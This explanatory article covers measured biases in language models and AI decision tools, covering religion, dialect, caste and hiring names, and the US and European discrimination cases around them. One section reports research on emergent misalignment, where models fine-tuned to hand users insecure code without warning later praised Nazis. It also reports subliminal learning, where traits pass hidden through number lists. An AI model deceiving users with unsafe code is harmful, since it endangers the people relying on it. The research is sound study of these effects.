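Abid and colleagues counted a story as violent if it contained a keyword from their list, even inside a longer word. The list included "shot" and "ax", so a story about two shots of vodka or a relaxing evening would count. The 66% may therefore be too high, but they used the same keywords for every religion, so false matches can hardly explain a gap of about 50 percentage points.

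The stories were still consistently violent when the two Muslims walked into a mosque "to worship peacefully". Putting a compliment first, such as "Muslims are hard-working", worked better. Across 50 positive adjectives, the violent share fell to 46%, and with the six most effective ones it fell to 20%. "Calm" made little difference, whereas "luxurious" steered the stories towards money. The compliments seem to have changed what the stories were about without removing the association between Muslims and violence.

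A model can learn such an association from accurate text. Suppose a news archive has 1,000 accurate articles that mention a religious group without insulting it, and 600 of them report attacks by its members (the figures are invented). A model that predicts these articles well will often continue a sentence about the group with an attack, even though the attackers may be a tiny fraction of its members. The web also contains plenty of open hostility towards Muslims, and Abid and colleagues did not measure how much each kind of text contributed.

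### What human feedback changed

OpenAI then retrained GPT-3 on human ratings, partly to reduce offensive output, and called the result InstructGPT. In this kind of training, people rate a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Further training adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023), Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney repeated the test on InstructGPT and read the stories that the keywords had picked out to remove false alarms. Few of the 1,200 stories about members of different religions were violent, and the bias against Muslims was weak. When they replaced words such as "Muslims" with invented full names typical of each religion, the rate of violent stories rose several-fold and the bias against Muslims was clear again.

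ChatGPT, the next model they tested, produced violent stories about as often as InstructGPT when the prompt used names. When the prompt used the word "Muslims", its bias was much stronger than InstructGPT's, though still weaker than GPT-3's, partly because of the stricter count. Human feedback had mainly reduced the bias triggered by the religion's name, and some of that improvement disappeared as OpenAI developed the model further.

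### One message in two dialects

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested language models with African-American English, a subtler clue to a person's background than a name like Mohammed. They adapted a method from research on human prejudice, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

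They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African-American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. The prompts never mentioned race. Tests on unpaired tweets in the two dialects gave similar results.

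For paired tweets, the association between an adjective x and the dialect is

association(x) = average over pairs of log [P(x | dialect version) / P(x | standard version)]

A positive result means the model links the adjective more strongly with African-American English. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69.

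Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They examined which adjectives the models linked with African American English, using adjectives from studies, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans which words best described various ethnic groups. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. Overall, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than the human stereotypes in any of these studies. When the prompt named African Americans openly, the models' adjectives were much more favourable.

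The models also matched writers with occupations. The jobs they linked least with African-American English included psychologist, professor and economist, and those they linked most included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

The model judged two imaginary criminal trials in which the only evidence about the defendant was a text in one of the dialects. In the first, it had to convict or acquit someone accused of an unspecified crime. In the second, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the model had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence.

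| Outcome | African-American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death | 27.7% | 22.8% |

These results about race come from laboratory tests that involved no real defendants. The averages mostly describe older, smaller models. Only 12 of the 72 combinations of model, type of text and prompt behind the death-sentence figures used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The effect was still in the same direction in every model family tested on convictions, and in every family except T5 for death sentences.

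Hofmann and colleagues tested the models with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could adequately explain the results. Texts with more features of African-American English also produced stronger stereotypes.

They examined the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. They scored the adjectives each model favoured from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

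| Average favourability of the adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

After training with human feedback, the open stereotypes became much more favourable, but the small change in the hidden ones could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues correctly say that human feedback "exacerbates the gap" between the two, but it did so by improving the open answers. This comparison covers only one pair of models. Across the other models, larger ones understood the dialect better and showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers.

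Raters may have missed the prejudice because someone who sees a model suggest work as a cook has no reason to object. They would notice it only by comparing that answer with the model's answer to the same message in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

Raters' preferences may even make things worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often preferred standard English to African-American English. It also cites estimates that as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections are written in the dialect, partly because filters such as those based on Perspective remove it.

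### Newer models and other dialects

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs to test three later models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. They asked the models to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They measured the gap on each trait as

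d = average difference between the paired ratings / standard deviation of those differences

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When the models rated each tweet separately, all three generally gave the standard version better marks. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 for how articulate a tweet was, but below 0.2 for determination. When the models rated both versions together, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by 52% on average. Asking for a comparison may lead a model to give the two texts different marks, but employers also ask for comparisons when they use a model to rank applicants.

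Spelling and polish could also legitimately affect ratings of articulateness, so those ratings are weaker evidence of prejudice than judgements about intelligence would be.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct Llama by training it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. When Llama rated the versions separately, the training narrowed the gap on about half the traits and widened it on others. The results were no more consistent when Llama was given the two versions together.

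German dialects provide a test in which race plays no part. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues paired 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven regional dialects, such as Bavarian, with standard German translations. They asked ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, to make choices about the two writers, such as which to recommend for a job as a psychiatrist and which for farm work. All ten models showed bias against dialect writers. Germans tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly, but in a word-association task the models linked them with unfriendliness. Since the passages came from an encyclopaedia, the slang and casual tone of tweets cannot explain the result.

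In both experiments, naming the dialect often increased the bias. Kondapally and colleagues found this mainly when the two versions appeared together, and say it contradicts Hofmann's results. But the findings may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, African Americans, while the later researchers named a way of writing. Human feedback may have trained models to describe ethnic groups, but not dialects, favorably.

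### Caste

The evidence on caste, India's hereditary system of social rank, is mixed. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on reducing caste bias, reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 favoured high castes such as Brahmins over Dalits, who rank lowest.

Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, asked nine models for advice on pay and prices in the Indian technology industry. Each of the 39,150 prompts described a person's qualifications or services and gave one fact about identity, such as caste, religion, region or disability. For two prompts that differed only in that fact and produced the figures a and b, the gap was

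gap = |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2)

The average gap across all nine models was 20.2%, about the same as predicting 900,000 rupees a year for one person and 1,100,000 for another. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest average gap, at 8.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 12.0% and GPT-5.4 averaged 19.0%. Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India, had the highest average, at 37.9%.

These averages cover all kinds of identity, and for most models the largest gaps were between urban and rural people, not between castes. The measure also ignores which group did better, so a model whose figures shifted arbitrarily with the wording would show a gap too. Nair and colleagues therefore checked whether the same groups did well each time, using a score that runs from 0 for no consistency to 1 for the same order every time. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, scoring 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish, a mixture of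 Hindi and English. Some groups tended to do better, but much of the variation followed no fixed order.

Surnames can indicate caste even when a résumé doesn't state it. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models with downloadable weights on 210 résumés for 14 Indian jobs. They made 80 versions of each résumé, some with surnames from castes and tribes that India's constitution protects and the rest with surnames from outside those groups. They found no significant difference between the two sets in scores or shortlisting. They cite another experiment in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and one on interview transcripts that found no effect.

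An average difference of zero can hide large differences between individuals. For one job in information technology, a model gave "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is from a protected group, 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same qualifications. In other cases the applicant from the protected group scored higher. These examples show that an applicant's score can depend on an irrelevant detail, but they are not evidence of bias against a caste, because Roy and colleagues picked them out afterwards.

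### Résumés with different names

Experiments with American names have produced conflicting results on race. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that turn a whole document into a list of numbers, much as a word vector represents a word. Such a model can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job advert. The models favoured white-associated names over Black-associated ones. They favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

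Karvonen and Marks (2025) found bias in the opposite direction when chatbots decided whom to interview. A simple instruction not to discriminate stopped working once they added realistic context to the prompt. The chatbots then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

Keita and colleagues review other experiments that fit neither pattern. In one, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher marks to women but lower marks to Black men. In another, models favoured white over Hispanic applicants, and acceptance rates varied across 820 wordings of the prompt.

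These experiments used different models, prompts and tasks, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the disagreement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used the same prompt and task for 14 models. For each of about 6,000 real entry-level job adverts, the researchers created four pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The model answered "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a phone interview. The race gap is the "yes" rate for white names minus the rate for Black names, in percentage points. A second comparison did the same for men and women.

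| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white names. Its gap was close to the 1.6 points by which human employers favoured white names in a large field experiment. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results, including Gemini 2.5 Flash's, would no longer be significant under a stricter standard that allows for testing many models.

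Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training first overcorrected the bias in the original text and then moved closer to neutral. The OpenAI models fit this description, since GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4 mini had no significant gap. But GLM-5.1, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu, favoured Black names by 1.60 points, and only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024, so the evidence for an industry-wide trend is weak. A typical gap of one point is much smaller than the 12 points that Karvonen and Marks reported, which suggests that the prompt can matter more than the model.

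Kondapally's dialect test also included two of these models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. Both had favoured Black names in the tests by Gao and colleagues, Llama by 3.01 points, the most of any model tested. Yet both gave tweets in African-American English worse marks than the same messages in standard English. The tasks differ in several ways, so dialect may not be the only reason for the contrast. Still, an employer who tested either model only by changing names might conclude that it would not disadvantage Black applicants, and miss how it responds to the way some of them write.

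Changing the question can also change who benefits. Most of the later models in the "yes" or "no" test favoured women, but Keita and colleagues found that models favoured men when asked about pay. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary while acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The differences between ethnic groups varied from model to model.

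The male and female versions in that experiment differed in their descriptions as well as the name, with men called "decisive", for example, and women "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

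*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that one version of ChatGPT rated résumés with Black-associated names higher than résumés without a name, but only when the candidate was underqualified.

Even the order of the résumés can affect the result. Roy and colleagues showed their four models two résumés at a time, one clearly stronger. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. Employers who compare applicants this way would need to run each pair in both orders.

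All these experiments were laboratory tests with invented names and no real vacancies. Companies also use AI to screen real applicants, as the lawsuit against the software company Workday illustrates. Having a person check the results may not remove a bias. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

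### Fine-tuning on flawed code

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a particular job. These examples are far easier to inspect than 570 gigabytes of web text, but two experiments from 2025 showed that a model can learn something from them that has no obvious connection to their content.

In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws, without warning the user. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis. The original models almost never did this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research found the same effect in several model families and sizes.

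In control experiments, Betley and colleagues did not find this effect in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the flawed code when the requests explained that it was for a computer security class. The code for the class was equally unsafe, but the answers no longer deceived anyone. This suggests that the original models had generalised from the deception, since giving someone dangerous code without a warning resembles other ways of harming people.

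A search of the training examples for racist language would have found nothing, though a good programmer could have spotted the flaws in the code. Praise for Nazis is plainly racist, but the experiment covered many kinds of harmful answers and was not designed to measure whether the models treated racial groups unequally.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In the second experiment, even an expert would see nothing wrong with the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student was then more likely than before to name cats as its favourite animal. They called this effect subliminal learning.

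This worked only when the teacher and student started from the same trained network, called a base model. The teacher's instruction seems to have slightly changed which numbers it chose, in a way that affected only a closely related model. If the numbers had contained an ordinary message, a different model should have been able to learn it too.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on a particular method of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original numbers alone and learns a small correction:

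W = W₀ + (α / r)BA

W₀ is one of the model's original tables of numbers, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product is the correction. The rank r sets how narrow they are, and α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together contain only 64,000.

In one experiment, a teacher model with a preference for wolves generated the numbers, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. Before fine-tuning, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal.

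| LoRA rank | Answers that mentioned wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect was strongest at middle ranks and weak or absent at low and high ranks. For the animals Nief and colleagues tested, it also disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. They think a student given a medium-sized correction reproduces the teacher's choice of numbers by also acquiring its preference, whereas other students match the numbers without acquiring it.

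The student's preference also depended on the instructions that came before the conversation. The instructions used in fine-tuning began with a statement that the model was Qwen. At rank 32, wolves appeared in 50.4% of answers with those instructions but only 12.9% without any instructions. For cats and eagles, switching off the correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

These results make subliminal learning look fragile, but calling all of it an "artifact" may be an overstatement. Cloud and colleagues found their most reliable effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose the service's method, so Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation there. LoRA is also common in commercial fine-tuning services, so an effect that occurs only with LoRA could still affect real products.

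Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, so their experiments do not show whether a racial prejudice could pass from one model to another in the same way.

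## When a neutral-looking system breaks the law

A rejected applicant usually cannot test a hiring model by giving it two résumés that differ only in the name, as a researcher can, because the employer or its supplier controls the model and the other applicants' records. She will also rarely find evidence that anyone meant to discriminate, so American claims about machine learning systems tend to rely on disparate impact, which does not require intent.

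### How a disparate-impact claim works

The worker must first prove a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two, as Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). Under Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination, the employer can then defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defence succeeds, the worker wins if she identifies a less harmful alternative that would meet the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt. Housing and lending claims follow much the same order.

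A learned model makes a disparity harder to prove. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for a student loan or a credit card about their race, so anyone testing for a disparity has to estimate race from names and addresses. When a model combines hundreds of features, it is also hard to isolate the specific practice that causes the disparity. Title VII lets a worker challenge the whole process if she can show that its parts cannot be analysed separately, but she still has to prove that the process caused the disparity.

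A learned model makes the employer's defence easier. The company in *Griggs* lost because its hiring requirements had no significant link to job performance. Developers choose a learned model because it predicts something, so an employer who uses one always has a correlation to offer as justification. Barocas and Selbst feared in their 2016 article that courts would accept this justification and that the law would permit much of the discrimination they described.

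Accuracy is a limited defence, because it only measures how well a model predicts the label it was trained on. The hospital software predicted patients' costs well but was bad at predicting how ill they were. An employer whose model copies its managers' past choices still has to show that those managers chose good workers.

A model can also be accurate only because its inputs stand in for a protected attribute. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan imagines a bank that predicts default from two facts, a change of surname and the number of joint accounts. Each explains half the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status, which lenders may not use to refuse a loan, it explains all the variation and the other two explain none. Fagan thinks the legality of the two features still depends on whether the bank could predict default equally well without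 them. In his example it could, because military service predicts default perfectly and is unrelated to marital status.

Real alternatives seldom match this closely. In an invented example, a bank tests two models on 2,000 old loans and then uses each to score the same new applicants.

| | Model with postcode | Model without postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on old loans | 1,700 (85.0%) | 1,696 (84.8%) |
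| White applicants approved | 60% | 58% |
| Black applicants approved | 40% | 48% |

Dropping the postcode raises the ratio of approval rates from 0.67 to 0.83, but the model makes four fewer correct predictions in 2,000. A difference that small could easily be chance, but a bank could still argue that the model without the postcode does not serve its needs equally well. Fagan would require a decision-maker to drop proxies when doing so does not reduce accuracy. For small losses, he suggests a legal cap on how strongly a model's features may stand in for a protected attribute, since small differences in accuracy probably reflect how accuracy is measured.

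American law generally leaves it to the plaintiff to find the second model, although the company has the data and can train as many versions as it likes. Fagan would keep the burden on the plaintiff, because he doubts that a defendant would search hard for evidence against itself. His proposal works only if the plaintiff can get data for testing.

### SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021. The management company rejected her because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. She sent references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

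Louis sued in 2022, along with another Black voucher holder and a community organisation. They alleged that the score relied too heavily on credit history and ignored vouchers. Public housing authorities pay on average over 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by the plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein. At that rate, the tenant of a flat that rents for $1,500 a month would owe about $405. The lawyers also cited median credit scores of 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers. If the allegations are right, the score counted old debts against these applicants but left out their vouchers, which mattered most to whether the landlord would get paid.

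SafeRent argued in its *Memo in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2022) that the tenants had shown neither a significant disparity nor a sufficiently strong causal link. It added that their theory would require companies to collect information on every applicant's race, and that housing law did not cover a company that made no housing decisions. The Justice Department sided with the tenants on the last point in January 2023. In July the judge agreed that the Fair Housing Act applied to SafeRent and let the claims under it proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the score discriminated, because at that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true.

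No court decided that question, because SafeRent settled for $2.275 million. The judge approved the settlement in November 2024, and her *Final Approval Order* (2024) bars anyone from treating it as an admission of fault. SafeRent maintained that its scores were lawful. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reported that for five years, SafeRent's customers must certify that an applicant has no voucher before they can get a score. An outside expert acceptable to the tenants' side must validate any new score. These terms mainly help voucher holders, and a Black applicant without a voucher could still lose points for her credit history.

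### Earnest

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. One feature of Earnest's lending model was the "Cohort Default Rate", which *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes as the average rate of loan defaults at particular colleges. The attorney general alleged that this feature disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. She also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for their rejection, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles with Student Loan Lender over AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*.

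The feature works like the postcode in the loan table, because the model rates an applicant as riskier if other people from her college defaulted. The feature may well predict defaults, but if students of different races attend different colleges, it also carries information about race.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* that Earnest had agreed to drop the feature and adopt written policies on its use of AI. Earnest also dropped a "knockout rule" based on immigration status, which did not look neutral. Ballard Spahr's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC* notes that the company admitted none of the allegations. Because the case settled, no judge had to weigh the feature's predictive value against its effect on Black and Hispanic borrowers, which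 would have been a good test of accuracy as a defence.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and alleges that he was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

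In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that anti-discrimination law did not cover a software supplier. In July 2024, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated the screening of applicants to its tools. She reasoned that otherwise an employer could avoid the law by handing its hiring to someone else. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, leaving only his claims of disparate impact.

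In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action over age discrimination, which people aged 40 or over could choose to join. One of the tools in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job advert and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said it did not recommend anyone. Lin answered that an applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a person at the employer made the final decision.

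In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled mostly in Workday's favor in a dispute over evidence. She held that the results of the company's bias tests on its tools were confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, which it did not control, although some of those customers had told the applicants to ask Workday for them. She did order Workday to produce demographic reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools for its own hiring. Fagan's condition that the person suing must have data to test is therefore far from met.

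On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed most of the expanded lawsuit to continue. Workday had objected that California's law could not protect people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, but she held that it could because the company allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also kept a claim that the tools can infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, without ruling on its merits, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

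In September the applicants asked the judge to certify a class action, which would cover people without requiring each of them to join. They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so it learns to prefer applicants similar to current employees. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reported that Workday disputes this.

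Workday replied on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings. Workday said that two firms had built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. The applicants' expert had not analysed age, because the data the applicants had obtained did not include it.

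Workday also pointed out that the applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is a fair but weak challenge to the causal link. By the applicants' figures, Workday's platform handled over 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 13 applications for each offer. Most applications are rejected with or without the software, so a moderate difference in people's chances would not be visible in lists of rejections. Detecting one would require comparing success rates by race and age, using records that the applicants have struggled to get. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

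### Apple Card, where the regulator found nothing unlawful

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, one of Apple's founders, said his limit was ten times his wife's. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

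In a March 2021 report covering nearly 400,000 applicants from New York, the department found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit records generally got similar results, and the bank could point to lawful reasons for the decisions people had complained about, such as credit scores, income and debt. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same credit limit, but lenders assess each person separately. Someone who has mostly used a spouse's card may have a thin credit record of her own. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and poor explanations.

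The complaints were reasonable grounds for an investigation but poor evidence of discrimination, since one couple's experience cannot show how a bank treats women in general. The finding also has limits, because comparing people with similar credit records does not reveal a difference in the average limits of men and women. Suppose everyone with a long credit record gets a limit of $20,000 and everyone else gets $5,000, and that 80% of men and 60% of women have long records. Men and women with the same record get the same limit, but the average is $17,000 for men and $14,000 for women. American law can accept that difference if the lender has a good business reason to use credit records and no equally effective alternative does less harm.

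### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits an apparently neutral rule that would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. The words "would put" mean that a claimant does not always need statistics on the rule's past effects. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it.

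The leading case on geographical proxies concerned electricity meters rather than software. In a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the electricity company CHEZ had fixed meters six or seven metres up to prevent tampering, while customers elsewhere had theirs at about eye level. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma herself, complained that she could not read her meter. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that she could rely on the Directive, because the practice disadvantaged her along with her Roma neighbours. The court accepted that preventing tampering was a legitimate aim, but said that even if nothing else worked as well, the practice would be unlawful if the harm to residents was out of proportion to that aim.

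This is the main difference from American law, where an employer with a valid justification wins unless someone identifies a suitable alternative. In the example of the two lending models, the two sides in an American case would argue over whether 84.8% is as good as 85.0%. A European court could accept that the postcode model is slightly better and still decide that four extra correct predictions in 2,000 do not justify turning away so many more Black applicants. The European test is more flexible, but its result is harder for a developer to predict.

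### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. The model's inputs included income and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Over the years, officials wrongly treated more than 20,000 parents as fraudsters, many of them from migrant families, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

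The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the tax authority had processed nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. It objected to the use of citizenship in the risk model and the use of nationality to search for organised fraud. In 2018 the tax authority also still held records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted long before. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million under privacy law in December 2021. The Race Equality Directive would have been a less certain legal basis, because it exempts differences of treatment based on nationality.

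This is only partly a case of neutral-looking data. Citizenship was openly listed as a feature, so anyone who read the list could have questioned it, and officials also singled out nationalities in investigations without using the model. The model influenced whose forms they checked, but what did most to ruin families was the policy of demanding a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, which did not come from the model. The other features, such as income, looked more neutral. Deleting citizenship might not have removed the disadvantage, just as leaving out ethnicity did not stop Rotterdam's model from using language skills.

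### The law in December 2026

In the United States, federal agencies used to pursue algorithmic discrimination themselves, as they did with Meta and Rite Aid. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told them to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and to start removing disparate impact from their regulations. The EEOC then told its staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from the rules for organisations that receive federal funds. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against the hiring guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule.

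An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so disparate impact remains in Title VII. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it too. Private lawsuits such as Mobley's can go ahead, but a worker who might once have had help from EEOC investigators now needs a lawyer willing to pay for experts.

States have moved the other way, and Massachusetts settled with Earnest less than three months after the order. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. California's rules on automated hiring took effect in October 2025 and require employers to keep relevant records for four years, which may help with missing evidence. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case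 Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk, and their developers must examine the training data for bias and try to correct it. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending.

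European privacy law normally restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion or health, which makes bias on those grounds hard to measure. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if they cannot do so with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records. They must limit who can see it, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. This answers part of SafeRent's objection about collecting race. But the Act does not oblige applicants to disclose their race, so the developer may still have too few records to test.

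### For and against disparate-impact liability

The best argument for this kind of liability is that rules requiring intent don't cover most of the harm. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's intent claims, and nobody has shown that the makers of the hospital software wanted to disadvantage Black patients. Liability also gives companies a reason to look for a better model even when the existing one is accurate and profitable.

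Opponents of disparate impact liability argue that it makes companies answer for inequalities they did not create, and that the safest response is to balance results by race. The Supreme Court considered such a response in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because no Black firefighter would have been promoted. The Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

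Other critics think the rule does too little. Fagan notes that statistical gaps are hard to prove and that courts accept very broad business needs, so a company can often justify its practice. The SafeRent and Workday disputes support his point about the difficulty of proof. Neither has produced a finding of discrimination after years of litigation, so they do not support the fear that companies face liability for every gap.

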